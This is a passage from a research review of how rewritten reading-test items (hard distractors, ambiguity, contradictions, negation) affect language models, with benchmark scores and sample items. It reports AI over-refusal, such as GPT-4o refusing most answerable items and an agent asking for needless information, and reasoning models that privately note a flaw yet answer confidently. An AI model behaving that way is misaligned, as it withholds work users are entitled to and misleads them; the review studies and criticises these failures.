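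Results on the document datasets vary in ways that reading skill doesn't easily explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG and from 87.3 to 37.4 on Musique, but only from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA. With hard distractors, five of the seven models scored between 26 and 33 on MultihopRAG, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.3 and gpt-oss-120b scored 72.4. Qwen3-30B scored 28.0 here but 61.0 as the untrained baseline in a later experiment in the same paper, which also used hard distractors. Something other than the distractors must have differed between the two runs, so the drops on MultihopRAG are weak evidence about any particular model.

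### Did the hard distractors leave the answers intact?

BBQ, one of the multiple-choice datasets, tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when it has too little information. In the examples that Lee and colleagues print, the correct option is always some version of "not enough info". In their results table, hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's BBQ score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Lee and colleagues nevertheless attribute the larger falls to random text, and conclude that harmless random content can make a model misbehave.

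This matters because a hard distractor can supply the missing information. In one BBQ item, two parents, Noor and Miguel, refused to sign a school permission slip, and the question is who strictly obeys their husband. The failing model's reasoning cites a story in the added text in which Noor, at home with a man who seems to be her husband, accepts his view. In another item, a bartender and a psychologist are talking to store security staff, and the question is which of them was not involved in theft. The distractor repeats the item's opening sentence, then describes a theft in the store. If the model treats these stories as part of the situation, "not enough info" may no longer be the best answer. The ferry item had the same problem when the question said only "the fire".

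The scoring is another reason for suspicion. Instead of plain accuracy, Lee and colleagues counted an item as correct if at least one of several attempts was right. They used eight attempts for tests that didn't originally specify a number. Random guessing on a question with three options would pass about 96% of the time under this rule. If BBQ was scored this way, DeepSeek-R1's 33.7 means it was wrong on all eight attempts for about two thirds of the items. Either a very effective distractor or a story that actually answers the question could cause that.

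A filter was supposed to remove such items. In the first check, a model receives the question, the gold answer and the distractor, and judges whether the distractor is consistent with the question and leaves its premise intact. In the second, it judges whether the distractor contains or implies the gold answer. Together the checks removed 2.7% of the items. Levy and colleagues, who checked their items by hand, had removed about 18%.

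The prompts for these checks would suit a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, but they fit a document of several thousand words poorly. Both describe the distractor as an "incorrect option", and the first requires it to be the same type of thing as the gold answer, such as a date if the answer is a date. The second prompt does include an instruction to reject anything that could be a valid alternative answer, which should in principle have caught a story about Noor's marriage.

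In this experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the new distractors, took the test, and judged any answer that an automatic checker had marked wrong.

### How much distracting text does it take?

NoisyBench compares inputs that have no distractors with inputs that have a great many. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the input length fixed and varied only the share of hard distractors. Each input contains one passage with the answer, shuffled among other passages of 100 to 150 tokens. The hard distractors are Wikipedia passages that share words with the question, and GPT-4o-mini removed any that contained the answer. The rest is either random Wikipedia text or filler that repeats sentences such as "The grass is green."

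The following scores are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on Natural Questions with filler. Each is based on 200 questions.

| Share of hard distractors | 4,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| 1% | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| 5% | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| 10% | 89.5 | 72.5 |
| 40% | 85.0 | 66.0 |
| 90% | 85.0 | 64.5 |
| 100% | 82.5 | 62.0 |

In the long inputs, accuracy falls by 25 points when all the distractors are hard, and 14.5 of those points (58%) are lost when only the first tenth are hard. If every distractor did equal damage, the first tenth would account for 10% of the drop. The newest model in the study, Qwen3-Next-80B from 2025, loses less but shows a similar pattern. Its accuracy falls from 91.5 to 84.5 with the first tenth, and to 77.5 when all the distractors are hard.

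Gao and colleagues explain the pattern by attention, the mechanism by which a model divides a fixed total of weight among the tokens it has read. If *p* is the share of hard distractors, the weight on the correct passage is roughly

*α*(*p*) = 1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*).

Here *a* is the pull of the distracting text if it were all filler, *b* is its pull if it were all hard distractors, and *c* is the pull of everything else, such as the instructions. In the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that look up information, a hard distractor token pulled about 340 times as strongly as a filler token on average. So when a tenth of the distracting text is hard, that tenth exerts 34 / (34 + 0.9), or about 97%, of the distracting pull. Replacing the remaining filler with hard distractors reduces the correct passage's share further, but most of the loss has already happened.

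The theory describes where the model's attention weight goes, but accuracy may not track that exactly. When Gao and colleagues made the model concentrate its attention more sharply, which should have favoured the correct passage, accuracy fell. They suggest that the model's other parts had adapted to the original setting during training.

The 4,000-token column matters more for someone rewriting a test, since most articles in reading tests are short. A tenth of a 4,000-token input is about three passages, compared with around a hundred for a 128,000-token input, and those three made no measurable difference. A few search results on the right topic are evidently not enough to lower even this small model's score on a short text. To make a short item harder, a rewriter has to write a near-answer that is closer to the correct one, or search for sentences that the target model gets wrong, as in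 *Breaking Focus*.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Lee and colleagues found that, with hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate than shorter ones, although one might expect written reasoning to help models discard irrelevant text. They generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. The longer answers were less accurate on every dataset they tried this way. Because they compared answers to the same question, the result can't be explained by hard questions getting longer answers. But a confused model may both write more and answer wrongly, so the length need not be the cause of the error.

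*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because it varies how much reasoning models are set to do. It adds authoritative-sounding false statements to medical questions. Going from no reasoning to medium reasoning reduced the rate at which these statements misled GPT-5.4 from 39.6% to 36.1%. More reasoning also lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 42.6% to 39.9%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, going from low to high reasoning raised the rate from 61.7% to 65.0%. These changes are small, and a false medical rule is a harsher test than a true sentence about another ferry.

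### Training against distractors

Instructions don't seem to help much. A prompt designed for finding information in large collections of text raised Qwen3-4B's NoisyBench average with hard distractors from 24.6 to 25.0. Training on example answers lowered it to 16.7. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and gets a reward for correct ones, raised it to 31.5. Lee and colleagues added a reward for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful part of the input, which raised it to 33.4. On the document datasets, this version gained only about three points over the untrained model, going from 33.1 to 36.7 on SealQA, 29.0 to 32.0 on MultihopRAG and 17.5 to 20.5 on Musique.

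Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions with highly distracting passages. Its accuracy on new questions from Natural Questions rose from 40.3% to 49.4%, compared with 46.9% after training on ordinary search results. But many of these questions came with no passage that contained the answer, so the model could get them right only from memory. Its accuracy on those rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. When the answer was in the text, accuracy was 59.8% after training on highly distracting passages and 62.4% after training on ordinary search results. Much of what the model learned was to disregard the passages, which shouldn't raise its score on a reading test.

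Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues at Meta (2025) made near-answers in *PRISMRAG* by changing the names, places and dates in the correct passage. They also loosened each question until both passages seemed to answer it. In a test, such loosened questions would risk the same fault as "the fire" in the ferry item, unless other information, such as the user's location or the date, showed which passage applied. Training Llama 3.1 70B on this material helped a little. On 643 questions with web pages, the full method scored 39.2, measured as the rate of correct answers minus the rate of false ones, compared with 37.0 without the distractor training and 34.2 for the original model.

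Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, try a different remedy. They put a small classifier in front of the language model to detect misleading documents. If it finds one, the system declines to answer, even if another document contains the correct answer. Their misleading documents include statements that contradict the correct answer, where refusing can be sensible, but also statements about a different subject. Given the Oster article and the Selby sentence, such a system might decline to answer even though the answer is plainly in the article. Won and colleagues would count that refusal as a success, but it would be scored as an error on a test with an answer-preserving rewrite.

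### Newer models

The available measurements of harmless distractors for 2026 models come from formal logic. *QMFOL* (2026) adds up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems, with 576 problems at each level. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 99.7% with no distractors to 98.8% with 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 85.9% to 76.6%. A control experiment indicated that the losses came mainly from the content of the added rules and only slightly from the extra length.

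*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) tests smaller open models on a fixed four-step deduction. Most models' scores stayed stable with 32 irrelevant rules added, and Qwen3.5-9B still got everything right with 128. DeepSeek-R1 14B, which was specially trained in reasoning, fell to 65% with 64 rules, while some models without such training still scored well.

These losses are mostly much smaller than those in NoisyBench. The models are newer, but the items are also less ambiguous, because a rule in a logic problem is either needed for the deduction or not, whereas it can be unclear whether a story about Noor's marriage counts as evidence. It is still not known how much a well-made distractor in an ordinary article would lower the scores of the strongest models of late 2026.

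## What should a model do when the rewrite makes the question vague or the article contradict itself?

Vague wording and contradictions often leave a question without a clear correct answer, whereas a distractor leaves the correct answer in the article. When there is no clear answer, the item tests whether the model notices, and a confident reply is an error even if it matches the old gold answer.

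The model could answer the most likely reading of the question, list the possible readings, report a contradiction in the article, ask for clarification or abstain. The best choice depends on how the rewrite removed the answer.

### Four ways to lose an answer

An ambiguous question has several definite readings, each with its own answer. A vague question has one reading, but its answer depends on a word without a sharp boundary, such as "long" or "expensive". When information is missing, the question is clear but the article lacks the fact needed to answer it. A contradictory article contains two statements that cannot both be true.

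| Problem | Ferry rewrite | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Add "A fire in 1961 put the Selby ferry out of service" and ask "When did a fire put the ferry out of service?" | Give both dates with the ferry each belongs to, or ask which ferry |
| Vagueness | Ask "Was the Oster ferry out of service for long?" | Give the fourteen months and point out that "long" depends on the standard, or ask for one |
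| Missing information | Cut "in April 1958" and ask for the date of the fire | State that the article gives no date |
| Contradiction | Add "The fire that stopped the Oster ferry broke out in June 1957" and ask for the date | Report both dates and that nothing in the article decides between them |

Simply abstaining ("The article does not settle this") is also correct for the ambiguous and contradictory versions, but it is less useful than the responses in the table. It is a poor reply to the vague question because the article gives the length of the closure.

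The Selby sentence can invalidate a distractor item, but it is harmless here if the scoring rule accepts both dates or a request for clarification.

A question can also remain answerable after the rewrite makes the article vaguer. If the rewriter changes "in April 1958" to "in the late 1950s", the gold answer becomes "the late 1950s", and a model that abstains is wrong.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for making a clear question ambiguous with as few changes as possible. The rewriter identifies the main subject and the "qualifier", the phrase that pins down a single answer, such as a year or a place. In "Who owned the Oster ferry in 1960?", the qualifier is "in 1960". Without it, the Dunn family and the council are both correct answers, because each owned the ferry for part of its history. The two questions differ by only two words, so if a model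 answers the original but asks for clarification of the rewrite, the missing qualifier is the likely reason.

### Several answers do not make a question ambiguous

In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous only if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answers Tbilisi and Atlanta belong to different Georgias. "Where is the Colosseum?" can also get several answers, but it is not ambiguous, since Rome, Italy and Europe are all true at once. An automatic check that asks a model the rewritten question many times and treats varied answers as a sign of ambiguity can therefore mislead a test maker.

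By this definition, "When did things change for the Oster ferry?" may not be ambiguous. The fire, the return to service and the sale were all changes, so a reply that lists all three dates is complete. A test that accepts only abstention or a clarifying question would mark that good reply as wrong.

To apply the definition, their detection system first uses a small classifier to catch malformed questions such as "what is the". A language model then produces up to ten candidate answers to each remaining question, and another model judges whether each pair of answers agrees, conflicts or is unrelated. A final classifier uses the pattern of conflicts to decide whether the question is ambiguous. The pattern matters because one invented answer tends to conflict with all the others, while real ambiguity produces conflicts spread across the set.

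Using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the system reached an F1 of 61.3 for ambiguous questions on well-formed factual questions without supporting text. This F1 is based on correctly flagged questions instead of shared words. Without the system, the same model reached 45.3 when its prompt included instructions about ambiguity and 3.7 with a plain question-answering prompt. On the full benchmark, with supporting passages where available, the system's F1 was 89.1, but 1,512 of the 2,249 ambiguous questions there are malformed and easy to spot. For the well-formed ambiguous questions, which are closer to what a rewriter would produce, F1 was 65.9, so a test maker can't yet leave this check to such a system.

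### When the text can settle a contradiction

Two conflicting dates don't always remove the answer. The article may contain a reason to prefer one of them:

- **A correction.** "An earlier report dated the fire to June 1957, but the harbour office has since corrected this to April 1958."
- **A better source.** The harbour log gives April 1958 and an anonymous blog gives June 1957.
- **Other facts in the text.** If the ferry returned in June 1959 after fourteen months, the fire was in April 1958. A fire in June 1957 would put the return in August 1958.

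In these cases the correct response is April 1958, ideally with a mention of the other date. A model can also answer a question that doesn't depend on the disputed detail. Both dates are in the 1950s, for example, so it can give the decade of the fire.

A later statement overrides an earlier one only if it is about the same matter and its writer meant it as a replacement. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into artificial workplace emails. A team may reverse a decision months into a project, but the emails must record and explain the reversal. Instead of a rewriter, *WINSYN* uses a generator that first produces a daily log of the project, then derives the emails and the gold answers from it. The test maker therefore knows which decision was in force on any date. Current models averaged below 80% on each of the four datasets, though the emails are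 also difficult for other reasons, such as evidence scattered over months.

If the article gives no reason to prefer either statement, the model should report the conflict. Readers may disagree about whether it does. In an example from RefusalBench, a test described below, a witness tells the police that a car was blue, then signs an affidavit that it was green. The gold response is to refuse because of the contradiction. But a reader could reasonably give more weight to the signed statement, so a fair scoring rule would accept "green, according to the affidavit, although the witness first described it as blue".

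### RefusalBench

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, used language models to turn answerable questions into unanswerable ones. They ran the experiments in June and July 2025. Their catalogue has 176 kinds of edit in six categories:

- ambiguity
- contradiction
- missing information
- a false premise, such as a question about a company's Mars division when the company has none
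- the wrong level of detail, such as a question about average pay when the text gives two salaries out of fifty
- a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts cannot supply

Vagueness has no category of its own. "Is the car expensive?", with a price but no benchmark, falls under opinion.

Each category has three intensities. The rewriter receives a category, an intensity and a list of about ten edits, and must apply exactly one of the edits. At low intensity, the target model should still answer. For example, a text gives a lake's area as about 100 square kilometres and later as 98, and the question is whether it exceeds 90. At medium intensity, the model should refuse, as when an archive and a history book give different years for a treaty. At high intensity, the defect is obvious, such as revenue of $2 billion in one sentence and $20 million in another. Without the low-intensity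 items, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Muhamed and colleagues built two benchmarks, each from 100 questions that strong models had answered correctly before the edit. One has 1,600 items, each with a single Wikipedia passage. The other has 1,506 items, each with ten search results, at most five of them relevant. Four models wrote the edits, and all four had to approve an item before it entered the test.

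The target model must either answer or output one of seven refusal codes, one for each category and one for anything else. Refusal accuracy is the share of unanswerable items on which it outputs the right code. The table lists this separately from whether the model refuses at all. All figures are percentages.

| Model | One document: refused unanswerable items | Right code | Refused answerable items | Several documents: refused unanswerable items | Right code | Refused answerable items |
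|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.1 | 73.0 | 32.2 | 53.0 | 36.1 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.0 | 67.5 | 33.0 | 64.6 | 45.9 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9 | 62.3 | 36.7 | 70.3 | 47.4 | 53.6 |
| o4-mini | 78.5 | 52.0 | 17.8 | 52.1 | 26.2 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7 | 51.8 | 62.8 | 94.0 | 39.9 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0 | 46.3 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 27.8 | 28.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with one document, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best with several, at 47.4%. Both models had also approved every item as verifiers, which may have given them an advantage.

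The next table shows which defects the models missed, averaged over nine models from 2024 and 2025.

| Defect | One document: answered anyway | Right code | Several documents: answered anyway | Right code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50% | 31% | 32% | 38% |
| Contradiction | 12% | 83% | 44% | 42% |
| Missing information | 12% | 88% | 57% | 29% |
| False premise | 4% | 53% | 12% | 53% |
| Wrong level of detail | 6% | 8% | 53% | 3% |
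| Opinion or prediction | 10% | 50% | 33% | 26% |

When given one document, models answered half of the ambiguous items but only an eighth of the contradictory ones. Ambiguity is harder to notice because a model can settle on one reading and find a good answer to it, whereas a contradiction puts two incompatible values in a short text. Faulty items account for little of the difference, since an expert who checked a sample rejected about 12% of the ambiguous items and 3% of the contradictory ones.

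With several documents, models named only 42% of the contradictions, compared with 83% before. The conflicting statements can be many paragraphs apart, and other passages may support one side. If four passages date an event to 1958 and one to 1957, it is sensible to answer 1958, and a good reply would mention the exception. Similarly, removing a fact from one passage may leave traces of it in another. The rate probably fell partly because models missed defects and partly because some defects mattered less in a larger set of texts.

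With ambiguity, by contrast, the target model answered fewer items when there were several documents. This may be because the instructions for the ten-passage test required the rewriter to put the ambiguity in the question or in several passages, so that the target model could not avoid it by relying on a clearer passage.

### Refusing too much

GPT-4o refused 95.7% of the unanswerable single-document items, more than any other model, but it also refused 62.8% of the items it should have answered. With several documents, it refused 94.0% of the unanswerable items and 89.1% of the answerable ones, so whether it refused depended little on whether the text contained an answer.

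The difference between the two refusal rates is a better guide to whether a model notices the defect. With one document, o4-mini has the largest difference, at 61 percentage points, although its refusal accuracy is only 52.0%. The difference is 57 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 33 for GPT-4o. With several documents, Claude Sonnet 4 has the largest difference, at 27 points. DeepSeek-R1 has the best refusal accuracy with several documents, but a difference of only 17 points.

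Some apparent over-refusal comes from the test. In one low-intensity example, the question is about findings from a Mars rover's new lidar sensor, but in the text the rover found traces of water with its drill. The gold answer is "traces of water", which the lidar sensor did not find. The prompt tells the model to use the false-premise code when a question assumes something the text does not support, so a model that refuses this question is following its instructions.

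This flaw can't explain most of GPT-4o's refusals with one document, because only 94 of the 536 low-intensity items are false-premise edits. With several documents, 177 of 450 are, so they could distort the over-refusal rate more.

### Do refusal codes penalise reasonable replies?

The prompt tells the model to output only the refusal code when it refuses, which a person would rarely do. In one example, a text mentions a grey harbour seal and a document with a red wax seal, and the question is "What colour is the seal?" The reply "The animal is grey and the wax seal is red" would help a reader. But RefusalBench's judge has to classify each response as either an attempted answer or a refusal code, so this reply would probably count as a failure to refuse. Models may have given replies like this to some of the 50% of ambiguous items they "answered anyway", although the instruction to output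 only the code discourages them.

The codes also overlap. When the gold code was "wrong level of detail", models chose the code for missing information 82% of the time. In one example with this gold code, the question is about the amino acid sequence of a protein in lions, and the text only describes the lion as a large mammal. The prompt defines missing information as a fact that is entirely absent, which fits this example better than the gold code does.

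Other examples in the catalogue have doubtful labels. In one, the log records that either John or Sarah left a meeting early, but not which. The question "Who left the meeting early?" has only one reading, and the log lacks the fact needed to answer it, but the gold code is "ambiguous". Another example gives the sentence "The old man the boats" and asks who manned the boats. The sentence is hard to parse, but its only grammatical reading has "man" as the verb. The answer is therefore "the old", yet the gold response is to refuse.

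The objection to forced codes is sound for refusal accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell 27 points short of a perfect score with one document, and 16 of those points came from refusals with the wrong code. But the objection does not account for the other 11 points, GPT-4o's refusals of answerable items, or the high rate of answers with several documents.

A test could instead allow free replies and have a judge accept any suitable response. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does this, counting a reply as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for example by expressing uncertainty, adding caveats or answering only part of the question. The reply about the two seals might still be borderline, because it answers both readings directly. Under such a broad definition, a model could also pass by hedging every answer. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore measured how often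 abstentions were appropriate, and found that they usually were. Their judge, a small Llama model, matched human labels 88% of the time.

The scoring rule for a rewritten reading test could list the acceptable responses to each item, as the ferry table does. The judge would then check a specific point, such as whether the reply gives both dates, instead of deciding what counts as a refusal in general.

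### Not knowing a fact and not finding it in the text

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some concern facts that nobody knows, or events after the model's training. Others come with a text that lacks a necessary detail. Declining these questions takes different skills. A question about an unsolved mystery requires knowledge that the mystery is unsolved. If the rewriter has cut the date needed for the ferry question, the model has to check the article and not fill the gap with a plausible year.

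The models tested, from 2025 and earlier, abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details missing. Making models larger had almost no effect on how well they abstained on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one family of models at different stages of its later training. Training on example answers and on human preferences made the models abstain more often in most scenarios, but less often when the text lacked a necessary detail. A model that learns to abstain when it doesn't know a fact may therefore still answer when an article leaves out something it needs, so scores on factual recall are a poor substitute for a reading test.

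### Longer reasoning

In RefusalBench, more reasoning made almost no difference to how well a model spotted that something was missing. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal accuracy was 73.0% without a reasoning allowance, 73.9% with 1,024 tokens of reasoning and 71.9% with 4,096. These differences are within the margin of error. Its accuracy on answerable items fell from 57.7% to 56.1%.

In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models before and after extra training in reasoning, and found that the training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had focused on. In some tests they deleted the information before the final question, and the reasoning models often made up what was missing. When one model was allowed to reason at greater length, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often,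 and in one dataset less often. OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent pattern.

A model's reasoning often correctly notes the flaw in the question or article. Kirichenko and colleagues found cases where models expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems and still answer the unsolvable ones.

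*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was. All the reasoning models still abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a comparison experiment. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but then kept trying to solve the problem.

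Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a reward for correct responses and a penalty for continuing to reason after they had established whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. This suggests that the earlier failures came partly from what training had rewarded. Rewarding a model only for reaching the correct answer does little to train it to conclude that a question has no correct answer.

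### Evidence from newer models

The RefusalBench scores are more than a year old, and stronger models have appeared since. Some tests from 2026 cover related skills, but they don't cover reading an article with a defect.

The research institute Ai2 released *XYBench* in November 2026, with 8,115 requests that are each based on a misconception. For example, someone might ask how to thicken frosting that slides off cupcakes, when the real problem is that the cupcakes are too warm. On questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, GPT-5 mentioned a solution to the real problem in 71% of its replies, compared with 67% for the top human answers. But it focused on that solution in only 41% of replies, compared with 55% for people. The other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also tended to keep to the user's mistaken approach. A judge should therefore check whether the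 reply to a rewritten item with a false premise corrects that premise, since a passing mention may leave the reader misled.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests models that carry out tasks with software tools, and its case studies include both failures to mention ambiguity and unnecessary questions. Given an ambiguous request, Gemini 3 Flash picked the year 2020 without mentioning that other years were possible. Claude Opus 4.7 interpreted "finalize" as saving a message instead of sending it, which was safe but left the ambiguity unmentioned. In another task, Opus stopped to ask for the customer's account number even though the request already contained the order number and everything else the task required.

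## What does adding negation test?

Adding a negative word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while leaving almost all the other words the same, so a model that finds answers by matching words is likely to miss the change. The negative word or phrase is called the cue, and the part of the sentence it applies to is its scope. In "The ferry did not carry lorries or buses", the cue is "not" and the scope is "carry lorries or buses". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) treats finding the cue and working out its scope as two separate tasks.

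Cues can also be parts of words, as in "illegal" or "careless", or phrases such as "no longer" and "with the exception of". Tan and Blanco (2026) list 214 cues in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, and 167 of them are words with a negative prefix or suffix. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on the same content differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not". A rewriter that only inserts "not" therefore tests a small part of the ability to handle negation.

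### Four ways to add a negation

For the examples below, suppose the ferry article also contains the sentence "It did not carry lorries or buses."

| Rewrite | Ferry example | Effect on the answer | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double negative | "A fire in April 1958 did not fail to put it out of service." | Preserves it | The model reacts to negative words without combining them |
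| Reversed statement | "A fire in April 1958 did not put it out of service, and it ran every day for the rest of that year." | Changes it: the ferry was running in December 1958 | The model ignores the cue, or answers from memory |
| Changed scope | "It did not carry lorries, but it did carry buses." | Changes it for a question about buses | The model applies the negation to the wrong thing |
| Negated question | "Who no longer owned the ferry after 1964?" | Changes it from the council to the Dunn family | The model answers as if the negative words were absent |

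A test needs both double negatives and reversals, because a model that ignores negation will get the double negatives right, and one that flips its answer whenever "not" appears will get the reversals right.

Each type can also break an item in its own way. Two negatives don't always cancel out. For example, "not uncommon" is weaker than "common". A change of scope can make the sentence ambiguous. "The ferry did not close because of the fire" could mean that it stayed open or that it closed for some other reason.

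The choice of negating word can change the answer to a question. The Dunn family could be a correct answer to "Who did not own the ferry in 1965?" but not to "Who never owned the ferry?" In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used grammatical rules to build 126,756 negated prompts, then had GPT-5.6 Luna check them. It rejected 17%, nearly all because the negation did not apply to the original statement as a whole. Of these scope failures, 84% involved "never". The model was stricter than people about "never", though the three human annotators also disagreed among themselves about it.

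Many negated questions have no single answer. For example, the question of who did not own a particular ferry in 1965 has billions of correct answers. The rewriting prompt in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) therefore requires exactly one negative word and a "finite, verifiable answer".

### Testing the affirmative version too

Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The ferry did not carry lorries or buses", and a model answers that a bus could cross on it. The model may have missed the "not", or it may not have understood the question at all. Testing it on a version with the sentence "It carried lorries and buses" helps to show which. If the model gets the affirmative version right and the negated one wrong, Gill and colleagues count this as a failure on negation. If it gets only the negated version right, that suggests it used a shortcut, such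 as habitually answering "no". If it gets both wrong, the problem is probably more general.

One pair is weak evidence when the answers are "yes" and "no", since a guess is right half the time. Evaluators have to compare error rates over many pairs.

### Carrying a reversal through the article

The easiest way to reverse the ferry's second sentence is to insert "not" and adjust the verb:

> A fire in April 1958 did not put it out of service, and it returned fourteen months later.

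The rewrite was meant to change the answer, but it contradicts itself, because the ferry cannot return if it never stopped. A reader asked whether the ferry was running in December 1958 could answer "yes" from the first half of the sentence or "no" from the second. If the answer key has "yes", it penalises a model that detects the conflict.

The same thing can happen across a whole article. A later paragraph might mention passengers who took the bus during the closure, or a ceremony to mark the reopening. After reversing a fact, the rewriter therefore has to find every statement in the article that depends on the old one, then change or remove it. In the ferry article, "it returned fourteen months later" becomes "it ran every day for the rest of that year", while the sentence about the council can stay.

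The question needs the same check. "When did a fire put the Oster ferry out of service?" has no answer after the reversal, because no fire put the ferry out of service. "Was the ferry running in December 1958?" can be answered from both versions of the article, and its answer changes from "no" to "yes".

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong with a local edit. Llama 3.3 70B found the words in a document that supported a claim, rewrote only those words to support the opposite, and then judged its own edits. Two people checked 120 of the edits it had approved. One found that the document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of cases, and the other in 58%, so even the more lenient rater found that about one edit in eight had left the old claim standing. The failure rate in the full set may be lower, because half of this sample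 consisted of pairs that an automatic similarity check had marked as doubtful. The raters also often disagreed.

Gill and colleagues got better edits from GPT-4 Turbo by prompting it in stages. To make an affirmative edit, which removes a negation, the model first identified what the cue negated, then replaced the cue with its opposite ("rarely" with "often"), then fitted the result into the passage. To change the scope, it wrote a question whose answer was the negated thing, then edited the passage so that the answer changed. Researchers in language processing judged a small sample of the edits, and found 84% of the affirmative edits and 65% of the scope edits valid. They accepted a similar share, 61%, of scope edits written by people.

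### CondaQA

Those human-written edits come from *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022), a reading test built around negation. It has 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages, and the answer to 97% of the test questions is "yes", "no" or "don't know". The questions are about what follows from the negated statement, so a model can't just copy the answer from the text.

One passage describes a house fire that destroyed nearly everything the musician Gram Parsons owned, "with the exception of a guitar and a prized Jaguar automobile". A suitable question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire. Crowdworkers made three edits to each passage, which for this one could be:

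- **Paraphrase edit:** only the guitar and the car survived. The answer is still "yes".
- **Scope edit:** the fire destroyed everything, including the guitar, with the exception of the car. The answer is now "no".
- **Affirmative edit:** the fire destroyed everything he owned. The answer is "no".

Ravichander and colleagues told crowdworkers to edit other sentences wherever the passage would otherwise contradict itself. Five more people then answered every question in the test set. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of them agreed, except for some "don't know" questions that the researchers checked themselves.

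The original passage and its three edits form a bundle. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Full-bundle consistency is the share of bundles in which the model answers correctly for all four passages. Each of the last three columns below gives consistency for the original passage paired with one edit. All figures are percentages.

| | Accuracy | Full bundle | Paraphrase pair | Scope pair | Affirmative pair |
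|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2022) | 91.9 | 81.6 | 93.6 | 86.5 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2025) | 78.8 | 48.5 | 76.5 | 62.8 | 67.3 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 72.4 | 45.9 | 69.6 | 55.5 | 56.9 |
| UnifiedQA-v2 3B (2022) | 73.3 | 42.2 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 57.2 |
| Always "no" | 47.8 | 1.4 | 51.5 | 16.5 | 8.7 |

Gill and colleagues published the 2025 scores. UnifiedQA-v2, the best model in the 2022 study, is small by current standards but was trained on CondaQA's training questions. Three years later, o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored within four points of it in every column.

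### Why consistency falls further than accuracy

A bundle of four counts as consistent only if the model gets all four answers right. A model that made exactly one mistake in every bundle would therefore have an accuracy of 75% and a consistency of zero. If it made the same number of mistakes by getting every answer wrong in a quarter of the bundles and none wrong in the rest, both scores would be 75%.

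Between these extremes, suppose that each answer is correct with probability *a*, independently of the others. Then

consistency = *a*⁴.

If mistakes were independent, consistency would be 27% for o3-mini (0.724⁴) and 39% for Llama 3.3 (0.788⁴). Their measured consistency is higher, at 45.9% and 48.5%, so their mistakes cluster in particular bundles. For people, the same calculation gives 71%, and measured consistency is 81.6%. These comparisons are rough because consistency leaves out any question that lost one of its four passages during validation.

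Much of the fall from accuracy to consistency therefore comes from how consistency is calculated, and people's scores fall too. But consistency also removes credit for answers that don't depend on the passage. Always answering "no" gets nearly half the questions right but almost no complete bundles, because 71% of scope edits and 78% of affirmative edits change the answer. Tan and Blanco found that Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 48.6% on accuracy and 2.1% on consistency, hardly better than always answering "no".

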